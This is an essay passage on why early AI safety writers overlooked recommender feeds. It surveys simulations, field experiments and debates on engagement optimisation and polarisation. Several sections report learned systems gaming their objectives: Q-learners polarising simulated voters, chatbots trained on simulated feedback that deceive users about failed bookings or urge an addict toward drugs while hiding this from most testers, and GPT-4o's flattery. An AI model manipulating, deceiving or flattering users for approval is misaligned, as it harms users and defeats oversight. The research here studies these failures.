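Christiano's main worry was that engineers knew how to make a system maximise a number they could easily calculate, but not how to make it do what people wanted. A feed that maximises watch time has this fault, but his example was an automated company that maximises profit and becomes more powerful than its owners or the police. The turn to ordinary machine learning had changed the methods alignment researchers discussed more than it had changed their examples.

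### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the AI textbook, gave recommender systems a much larger part. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users' preferences, so that they become easier to predict, than by showing them what they already like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blamed these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, among other things.

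An invented example shows when a feed would have an incentive to do this. Suppose a site can show a user either broad items, which get 0.4 clicks a day, or provocative ones, which get 0.2 clicks a day for the first three days. The user then develops a taste for the provocative items, and they get 0.7 clicks a day for the next seven days.

| Days that count towards the score | Clicks from broad items | Clicks from provocative items | Better choice |
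|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Broad |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 | Provocative |

An optimiser that maximises a user's clicks over one day shows broad items, while one that maximises the same user's clicks over ten days shows provocative items. The choice changes when the horizon is longer than five days.

The result also depends on how many users put up with the first three days. If 40 per cent of them leave after day three, the provocative items earn 0.6 + 0.6 × 4.9, or 3.54 clicks per original user, and the broad items again earn more. But if the company measures clicks per daily visit, the users who left drop out of the average, and the provocative items score 0.49 against 0.4. A company could therefore lose both users and clicks while its main metric improved.

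A one-day horizon removes the incentive to change people's tastes, but it does not stop the feed from responding to a change. If the user has picked up a taste for provocative items elsewhere, the one-day optimiser will also show those items, because 0.7 is more than 0.4.

Russell's argument fits a system that optimises over ten days much better than the systems he named. He was writing about algorithms that maximise the chance of a click, which take no account of clicks a week later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote with Carroll, Dragan and others, describes recommenders as traditionally short-sighted but reports a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

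A feed full of extreme videos would not prove Russell right either, because such videos may attract so many clicks on the first day that a system optimizing only for immediate clicks would also recommend them. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the system would still recommend those videos if they had no effect on what people liked later.

### Incentives that engineers cannot see

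A system designed to optimize short-term results may still come to pursue longer-term ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied programs that change their own future inputs. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by improving its predictions or by acquiring users who are easier to predict. Engineers normally intend only the first, but the accuracy score rewards both.

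They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its past self, either cooperating or defecting in each round. Cooperating costs it half a point immediately and adds a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 a round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round's score, so it should always defect. If it learned to cooperate, it was responding to an incentive they had meant to hide.

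Ordinary learners passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. No learner had an incentive to plan ahead, but those that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have better scores when the best were selected for copying.

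Cooperation also emerged without population-based training. In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time although it gave future rounds no weight. The learner usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the bonus for having cooperated before. This inflated its estimate of the reward from cooperating.

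The next experiment used a simple simulated news site. Showing a type of article to a type of user increased that group's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy, so the weaker predictors apparently could not exploit the effect.

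Krueger and colleagues point out that they built the drift into the site themselves. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift, even when the objective stays the same.

This may apply to web companies, although the experiments did not include one. A product team that keeps the version of a feed with the best monthly figures does roughly what population-based training does, and may therefore favour a version that happens to change users so that they click more.

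As a remedy, the researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gave up points to improve its surroundings, the next learner there would get the benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

### Polarising simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formalized Russell's worry with a causal diagram of a feed. The system can earn reward harmlessly, by making a good recommendation that the user clicks. It can also earn reward by changing what the user believes or likes, which leads to more clicks later. They say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations been unable to affect people's preferences.

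To see whether an algorithm would find the second route, they simulated a site that makes 30 political recommendations to each of five users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the other kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking posts from their own, to a maximum of 75 per cent. The researchers simplified this effect from studies of social media in which seeing opposing views had sometimes hardened people's opinions.

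A Q-learning system, this time one that took later rewards into account, learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, by which point they were more left-wing than before. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the political sides reversed. It could not polarise the centrist user, and showed them mostly centrist posts.

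This can increase total clicks. If the strong left user sees 30 left-wing posts and never changes, the expected total is 30 × 0.4, or 12 clicks. Suppose instead that ten right-wing posts are enough to push the user to the maximum. Those ten get about one click, but the remaining 20 posts then get 15, for a total of about 16.

An outside auditor might have misread this strategy because, halfway through the session, a left-wing user would have seen posts from all sides, as critics of the filter bubble usually ask for.

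The system used the same strategy on four users it had not been trained on, but gained little from it. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this more worrying, because their system kept arriving at the polarising strategy when they retrained it, even though a safer one would have done about as well. The similar rewards could also mean that a company would lose little by giving up the polarising strategy.

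Alignment researchers had already proposed ways to stop a machine from interfering with its own reward, but most of these do not apply to recommender systems. They assume that the reward depends on a fixed standard which the machine might corrupt. On a news site, the reward is still defined by clicks, but the user's tastes change. One proposal that could work in principle is to model a user's tastes at the start and reward the system according to that model, whatever the user later does. But if the user independently became interested in politics, the site would go on ignoring that interest.

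This experiment needed very little computing power and did not depend on recent advances, since Q-learning dates from 1989. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a 2005 paper on recommenders that take later rewards into account and a 2007 paper that applied Q-learning to web recommendations. Somebody at the Singularity Institute could have run a simulation like theirs in 2007, the same year Omohundro was explaining how a chess robot would resist being switched off.

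### Measuring a change in taste

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they released it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose.
2. Train a model on these records to infer each user's tastes and how they change.
3. Let the new recommender choose items for simulated users who behave as the model predicts.
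4. Compare the resulting tastes with those the users would have developed under a harmless alternative.

The fourth step is the hardest, because people's tastes change anyway and nobody wants a feed that prevents this. The researchers used two rough standards: the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a feed that picked items at random, which stood in for having no recommender.

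*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed a similar idea for the cleaning robot. The robot's designers could compare the state of the office with what it would have been if the robot had stood still, and penalise the difference. Carroll and colleagues in effect applied this comparison to the user's tastes instead of the office.

They tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable if their tastes shifted in certain directions. The table shows how much the users engaged with the recommended items and how highly they would have valued them by each of the two standards.

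| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step system, but judged by its users' original tastes, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon only partly protected against the shift.

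The penalty made the long-horizon system much more faithful to users' original tastes but reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that would matter to a company that sells adverts. The high scores in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the penalised systems on those same measures.

In practice a company could not observe its users' tastes directly, so the team repeated the test with a model that had seen only what users were shown and what they chose. The model ranked the two long-horizon systems, ordinary and penalised, in the correct order. However, it overestimated the ordinary system's combined score on the three measures, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might mistake a harmful feed for a mediocre one.

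All these experiments used simulated users whose tastes the researchers had made easy to change. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. The simulations show that ordinary algorithms can learn to manipulate users without being programmed to. Field experiments on real platforms are needed to test whether real users change enough for a system to detect and exploit.

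### Whether the subject deserved more attention

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to spend money and careers, should work on feeds. Many people in AI safety are effective altruists. Vendrov and Nixon wanted feeds to serve a user's "extrapolated volition", the kind of goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for a superintelligence in 2004. They suggested, for instance, that people could tell a feed in ordinary words that they wanted to get fit or see more of their friends.

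They based their estimate of the benefit on the 2.4 billion hours a day that people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which comes to 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1 per cent, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the problem full-time. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

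Vendrov and Nixon also thought the work would help with AGI. Recommender systems face constant attack from governments and marketers, so they would test a safety method harder than any laboratory could. They also receive feedback from billions of people, so researchers would soon learn whether an idea had worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 per cent of the AGI problem. They admitted that it might also do harm by making people too confident in AI or by giving companies new tools, which could be used to provoke anger as well as filter it out.

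An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they did not know what "aligned" meant in practice. The engineer thought people would surely choose Netflix's suggestions over random ones, but noted that they say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and that few of them rate anything. The engineer also asked what it would reveal about users' true preferences if following their stated wishes made more of them cancel. Another reader, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, proposed as a minimum standard that users should be better off with the system than without it. A third thought research was irrelevant because the algorithms already did what their owners intended.

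In 2021, Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took a more practical approach, collecting cases in which companies had changed real recommenders to promote values such as well-being, diversity and accuracy. Typically, people labelled examples of good and bad content, engineers trained a classifier on the labels, and the ranking formula used the classifier's output. This worked for a number of problems, but companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. Hadfield-Menell also worked with Carroll and Russell on the preference-shift paper, which used simulated users.

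Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was the most persistent sceptic. He thought the popular arguments about addiction and filter bubbles were poor. Vendrov and Nixon had cited four sources as evidence of harm, but two were news articles and one was a study of phones and thinking whose findings could apply equally to email. In October 2021 they added a note to their essay agreeing that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument did not depend on it.

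Shah was equally unimpressed by people who had studied the subject for years and still saw a problem, because he suspected that the bad arguments had drawn them to it. He said nobody knew whether recommenders were harmful, and that in such a complicated matter a plausible theory was only slightly better than a guess. Without a definite problem to solve, he argued, reformers could easily make things worse. A feed that followed people's considered judgements, for example, might cut out everything frivolous and stop being enjoyable.

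He also doubted that work on feeds would help with AGI. He saw the core of the alignment problem as an AI that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not met before. Recommenders do not do this, he argued, so anyone worried about AGI should work on AGI directly. Vendrov answered that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out new, complicated sequences of actions in a changing world. Shah replied that most such systems were better understood as repeating what had worked in the past.

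The experiment with political posts suggests that this distinction matters less than Shah thought. The Q-learning system only repeated what had worked, yet it carried out a three-stage strategy on new users. A machine can therefore manipulate people over time without planning in Shah's sense. But his objection to the evidence was sound, and the simulations do not resolve it, because their designers assumed the effect he wanted demonstrated.

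Supporters kept raising the subject, and in 2024 a post on LessWrong argued that recommendation algorithms make other catastrophes more likely by spreading distrust and keeping important subjects out of sight. Its example was a major report on climate change that got hardly any attention because it came out at the same time as Lionel Messi's move to a new football club. This argument requires only that attention is scarce and that the system directs most of it to less important subjects, whereas Russell's requires a machine that manipulates its users. One reader was surprised at how little response the post had received.

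### Chatbots that seek approval

By then AI companies had begun to train chatbots on users' reactions, which gave alignment researchers a new reason to care about systems that learn this way. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues, including Micah Carroll, who had led the work on preference shifts two years before, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate or deceive these users to get good ratings. One encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week, and others told customers that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

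Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involves a vulnerable user. The researchers added safety training and used a second model to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

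A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that it praised ridiculous business ideas and approved of a person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence of the signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt something was off. Bing's engineers had learned from their bug more than a decade earlier that users' behaviour can make a worse product look better.

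A chatbot can learn this kind of flattery without a long horizon, because a user may press the thumbs-up button right after reading a compliment. The GPT-4o update is therefore more like a feed full of misleading thumbnails than like the ten-day optimiser. If a company instead trained a chatbot on how often people came back over the following month, making users more dependent on the chatbot's approval would raise its score, just as developing a taste for provocative items did in the earlier example.

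Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described algorithmic feeds as the first misaligned AIs at scale. OpenAI itself repeated one of the feeds' best-known mistakes in a chatbot.

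## What experiments and trials say about harm

Real people's tastes and opinions may be harder to change than those of simulated users. Since 2020, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people and then asked about their opinions.

These experiments cover the social media feeds of the 2020s. Hardly anyone ran such tests on the search engines and online shops of the 2000s. The experiments show what this kind of system later became, which a writer in 2007 could only have guessed.

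Most of the experiments concern American politics, particularly affective polarization, meaning dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If one SD is 25 degrees on the thermometer, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 degrees.

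### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 outside academics design experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US presidential election. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not censor the findings. For three months the researchers changed some participants' feeds in one of three ways. The table gives the results for Facebook.

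| Change to the feed | What people then saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking algorithm | 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 15% more political content, 43% fewer uncivil posts | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change, though people knew less about the news |
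| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded share of 36%, against 54% in the control group | No significant change |

The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), was the most direct test of the filter bubble hypothesis. It began by measuring how one-sided people's feeds were. The median American user got 50 per cent of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 per cent from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

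Nyhan and colleagues then randomly chose some users from a sample of 23,377 and moved like-minded posts down their feeds. Neutral sources filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did, and these users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

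That does not rule out an effect that matters. If opinions on a question follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD would turn a 50–50 split into roughly 55–45, so a shift half that size could decide a close election.

The algorithm had a much clearer effect on how long people spent on the platform. Participants with the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time there each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. Removing the ranking cut daily use by about a fifth. Some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube instead (Klepper, 2023, *‘It’s not simple’*).

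Meta and the academics drew different conclusions. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal Science headlined its coverage "Wired to Split", and Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta asked Science to add a question mark. The leaders of the academic team said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, and noted that people had already used these platforms for years and also got news elsewhere. Clegg's conclusion was broader than the evidence, since the experiments tested three changes for three months and not the effect of having Facebook at all.

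### The emergency settings

The researchers compared the chronological feed with Facebook's standard feed, to which Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes at the time, designed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

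*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much this mattered from a separate set of Facebook data. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

In the original experiment, the ranked feed carried 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a reduction of 41 per cent. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of the untrustworthy posts the ranked feed would otherwise have carried, the usual figure would be roughly 78, and Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22 per cent.

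The size of the correction is uncertain, because the emergency period covered only a little over half of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. But the election may have produced a surge of false stories, in which case the changes removed more than 24 per cent.

This dispute is mainly about what people saw, so it does not overturn the finding about their attitudes. But that finding now applies to a feed that Meta had temporarily made safer. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that companies do not register changes to their algorithms the way scientists register their plans in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed until the study ended.

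### Switching an algorithm on

All three Facebook experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using the algorithm. If it had influenced them years earlier, turning it off for three months might not undo the effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one and of switching back the other way. In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose either feed, and about a quarter of those in the study had chosen the chronological one. The researchers, who did not need X's cooperation, randomly assigned 4,965 people to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

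| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

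The last row of the table suggests a reason. X's algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. If these users later went back to the chronological feed, they would still see the activists' posts. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that after the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

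People who choose a chronological feed are unusual, and another possible explanation is that they are easier to influence in ways the researchers did not measure. Only about 1,200 people were in this group, and the change came mostly from Republicans and independents. The political direction of the change probably also depends on the platform and the year, since X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

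The result supports part of Russell's argument, because a feed changed real people's opinions and the change seems to have outlasted the exposure. It does not support his explanation that an algorithm gains clicks by making its users more predictable. Posts in the ranked feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system that simply picked popular posts could have had the same effect.

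### What engagement ranking selects

Another kind of study examines what an algorithm chooses and whether users are happy with its choices. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which set it came from.

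Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

Users said they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more than the recent tweets, but they wanted to see the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Together, these results are good evidence that time on the site, a proxy metric, diverged from what people wanted.

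Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted also had problems. When the researchers did this, the selection became less angry, but it also included fewer tweets from the other side. The hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own party, while insults aimed at opponents remained about as common as before.

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so they could not tell whether the bad feeling lasted. They may also have underestimated the algorithm's influence, because writers learn which posts it rewards and their posts then appear in chronological feeds too.

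William Brady and colleagues ran a longer test on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports that they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Some got a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, some got a chronological feed, and some got a feed that gave less weight to extreme users.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* compared an engagement feed with a chronological one on Bluesky. According to a summary of the paper, the engagement feed carried up to 79 per cent more moral outrage after the election. People who used it thought partisans disliked each other more, and they enjoyed Bluesky less, but their own views on political issues did not become detectably more extreme.

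### Feeds that researchers re-ranked

Browser extensions let researchers rearrange a feed after the company has sent it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this to the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked those with at least four.

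For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds. People who saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. While reading, the first group also felt less angry and the second group angrier, by about 5 points out of 100, but this difference had gone by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension.

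The data are compatible with a warming of anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the experiment lasted only a week. It also tested the effect of hostile posts, not of X's algorithm. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts got more than non-political posts.

This result and the one from Facebook need not conflict, because the treatments were very different. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, and only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw was political. Among Piccardi's participants, 32 per cent was political, and the researchers removed the most hostile part of that political content.

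The largest test of alternative rankings used the same technique. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) rearranged what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The team included Jonathan Stray and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had earlier collected cases of companies adjusting their recommenders.

They tried five rankings. Two promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed politicians and groups taking unexpected positions, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

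Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news lowered the index the most, by just over 0.04 SD each.

The team had planned to examine ten outcomes and found significant changes in three. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result passing the usual threshold for significance. The polarization result only just passed that threshold, but it is more believable because Piccardi's team had found a change of similar size with a different method. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents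 or support for political violence.

The new rankings had surprisingly little effect on how long people used the platforms. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The rankings apparently made people a little less hostile, but people also rated their experience slightly worse, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

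Stray and colleagues think a company could achieve more than they did, since their extension did not work on phones. They also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, which gave politicians and journalists no reason to write different posts. Politicians and journalists might write differently if a platform changed its ranking for everybody.

### Facebook's internal research

Facebook had already made a change of that kind in January 2018, when it announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly posts that friends and relatives would talk about. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents that showed how the company scored these interactions. According to the Wall Street Journal, a like was worth 1 point, a simple reshare 5, and a substantial comment up to 30.

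Facebook wanted people to have conversations, but its formula also rewarded quarrels. It gave one point for a like and 30 for a long comment. A photograph of a new baby with 50 likes and one long comment would score 80, while an accusation against a politician with 10 likes and eight long, furious comments would score 250.

The Journal reported that Facebook's data scientists had found the change had unhealthy side effects on posts about politics and news. Political parties in Europe complained to the company that it had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Staff proposed corrections, and Facebook adopted some for political and health posts. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was reluctant to extend them if doing so would make people interact less.

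An experiment on individual users would miss this effect, because the treatment and control groups are both exposed to nastier politics. The leaked documents are therefore useful evidence of a harm that the 2020 experiments could not detect, although a party's estimate of its own behaviour is a weak measure of the harm's size.

Other leaked research included an internal survey in which 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This is what the girls believed, and they may be right, but the survey had no comparison group to show how they would have felt without Instagram.

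Haugen chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which to write about. Facebook said the coverage misrepresented its work. Even so, its staff had far better data than outsiders and were not writing for the public. Bagchi and colleagues also mention that some employees claimed the company withdrew its post-election safeguards for the sake of growth.

### Courts and regulators

Courts decide different questions from the ones researchers test in experiments. In the United States, families, school districts and states have sued Meta, YouTube and other companies over features that they argue make children use the products compulsively. The first of these cases to reach a jury went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. It concerned one young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood.

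A jury in such a case decides whether a company was careless and whether its carelessness was a substantial cause of one person's injuries. It can see internal emails and hear sworn testimony that no outside researcher would obtain. But it cannot observe how the same person would have grown up without the product, and a finding against a company does not establish how many other users it harmed.

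The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and children's well-being. A regulator can find that a company broke these rules without measuring any harm. In December 2025, for instance, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches that did not concern the effect of its feed: misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of adverts, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data.

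The last charge still matters for the evidence because Bagchi and colleagues had hoped the Act would help researchers audit platforms independently. Access to data had been getting worse, and Facebook had not updated the data set the team used since 2022.

### How large the harm is

The thermometer results are small compared with the polarization that people blame on feeds. Stray and colleagues use an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or 24 degrees in total. Much of that rise happened before social media existed. Their re-ranking reduced polarization by 1.5 degrees, about 6 per cent of the rise. Changing the ranking completely on every phone might do more, but nobody has tried it.

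Effects on well-being are also small on average. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines experiments that persuaded people to leave Facebook for a while, and estimates that leaving raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about politics. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reports that misinformation makes up a tiny part of what people see on social media.

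But averages can hide serious harm to a small share of users. If a feed with two billion users lowered the well-being of one in 100 of them, or 20 million people, by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, too little for any of these experiments to detect.

In 2018 United Nations investigators described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. This is the most serious accusation against a feed, but nobody ran an experiment in Myanmar. The investigators documented the hatred on Facebook but could not calculate how much of the violence would have happened without the platform.

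The measured effects are far too small to count as a catastrophe, but they matter in products that billions of people use. Much greater harm is possible, particularly through politicians and journalists who adapt to the ranking, but no study has yet measured it.

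## Explanations for where attention went

Nobody in 2007 had measured what feeds did to their users, so low measured harm cannot explain why the early safety writers ignored web systems. Some of those writers, and some people who joined them later, have since described their thinking. Their accounts suggest several explanations. Each, if true, should also have shaped the writers' other choices, so readers can test it against what they did.

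### What participants remember

Under Rob Bensinger's post *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), a reader commented that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and had lost. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed in two respects. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected some third kind of AI, neither symbolic nor connectionist, to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also thought nobody could align deep learning systems of the current kind, so it tried to invent designs that would be easier to align. It expected to fail but thought the attempt was worthwhile.

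Only the first of these was a forecast. Someone who was sure that neural networks would win could still have looked for a safer alternative. Yudkowsky has also conceded that the forecast was wrong, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking transformer layers could go.

David Krueger, who led the 2020 experiments on hidden incentives in a simulated news site, recalls in his 2026 memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that he was excited to hear about machine learning halfway through a degree he had started in 2007. He was disappointed when it turned out to be "glorified statistics", and concluded that nobody in AI had any idea how to build the real thing.

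Memories of this kind need checking. A commenter on effective altruist forums recalled a Facebook exchange in which Yudkowsky said that symbolic AI would lead to AGI and deep learning would not. The commenter dated the exchange to about 2017 in one place and to 2015 or 2016 in another. In January 2026 the commenter found the old messages, saw that the recollection had important details wrong, and told readers to treat it as unreliable. Yudkowsky's posts from 2008 harshly criticize symbolic AI.

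Famous scientists' recollections can also be hard to verify. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky later said that the journalist had made up the quotation, and that he himself had expected it to take between four and four hundred years. In a study of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky may have remembered correctly, but nobody can now tell. Recollections from the 2020s are therefore most useful where they agree with something the same people wrote at the time.

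### The size of the stakes

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gave the argument from stakes its best-known form. It compares speeding up technology with raising the chance that humanity survives to use it. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of flourishing. Nobody could speed up progress by nearly that much, so the paper concludes that a person who wants to do the most good should concentrate on survival.

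Anyone who accepts this should neglect every problem that cannot destroy or permanently cripple humanity, whether or not it involves computers. People around the Institute did tend to reason this way. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, describes meeting some of them soon after university. One argued strongly that she should put AI risk above the causes she had preferred, such as climate change. At a retreat in 2013, effective altruists debated whether the best cause was global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk, and the audience moved towards extinction risk.

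Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001, when he compared an AI that ran a city's traffic with a superintelligence. The evidence for this explanation therefore includes documents from the time as well as people's recollections.

However, the value of preventing extinction explains only the writers' choice of goal, not their choice of method. Suppose a year of work on decision theory raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, and a year spent studying advert auctions raises it by 0.0005. If preventing extinction has value V, the gains are 0.00001 × V and 0.000005 × V. Decision theory is twice as valuable, however large V is. If the two estimates were swapped, studying auctions would be twice as valuable.

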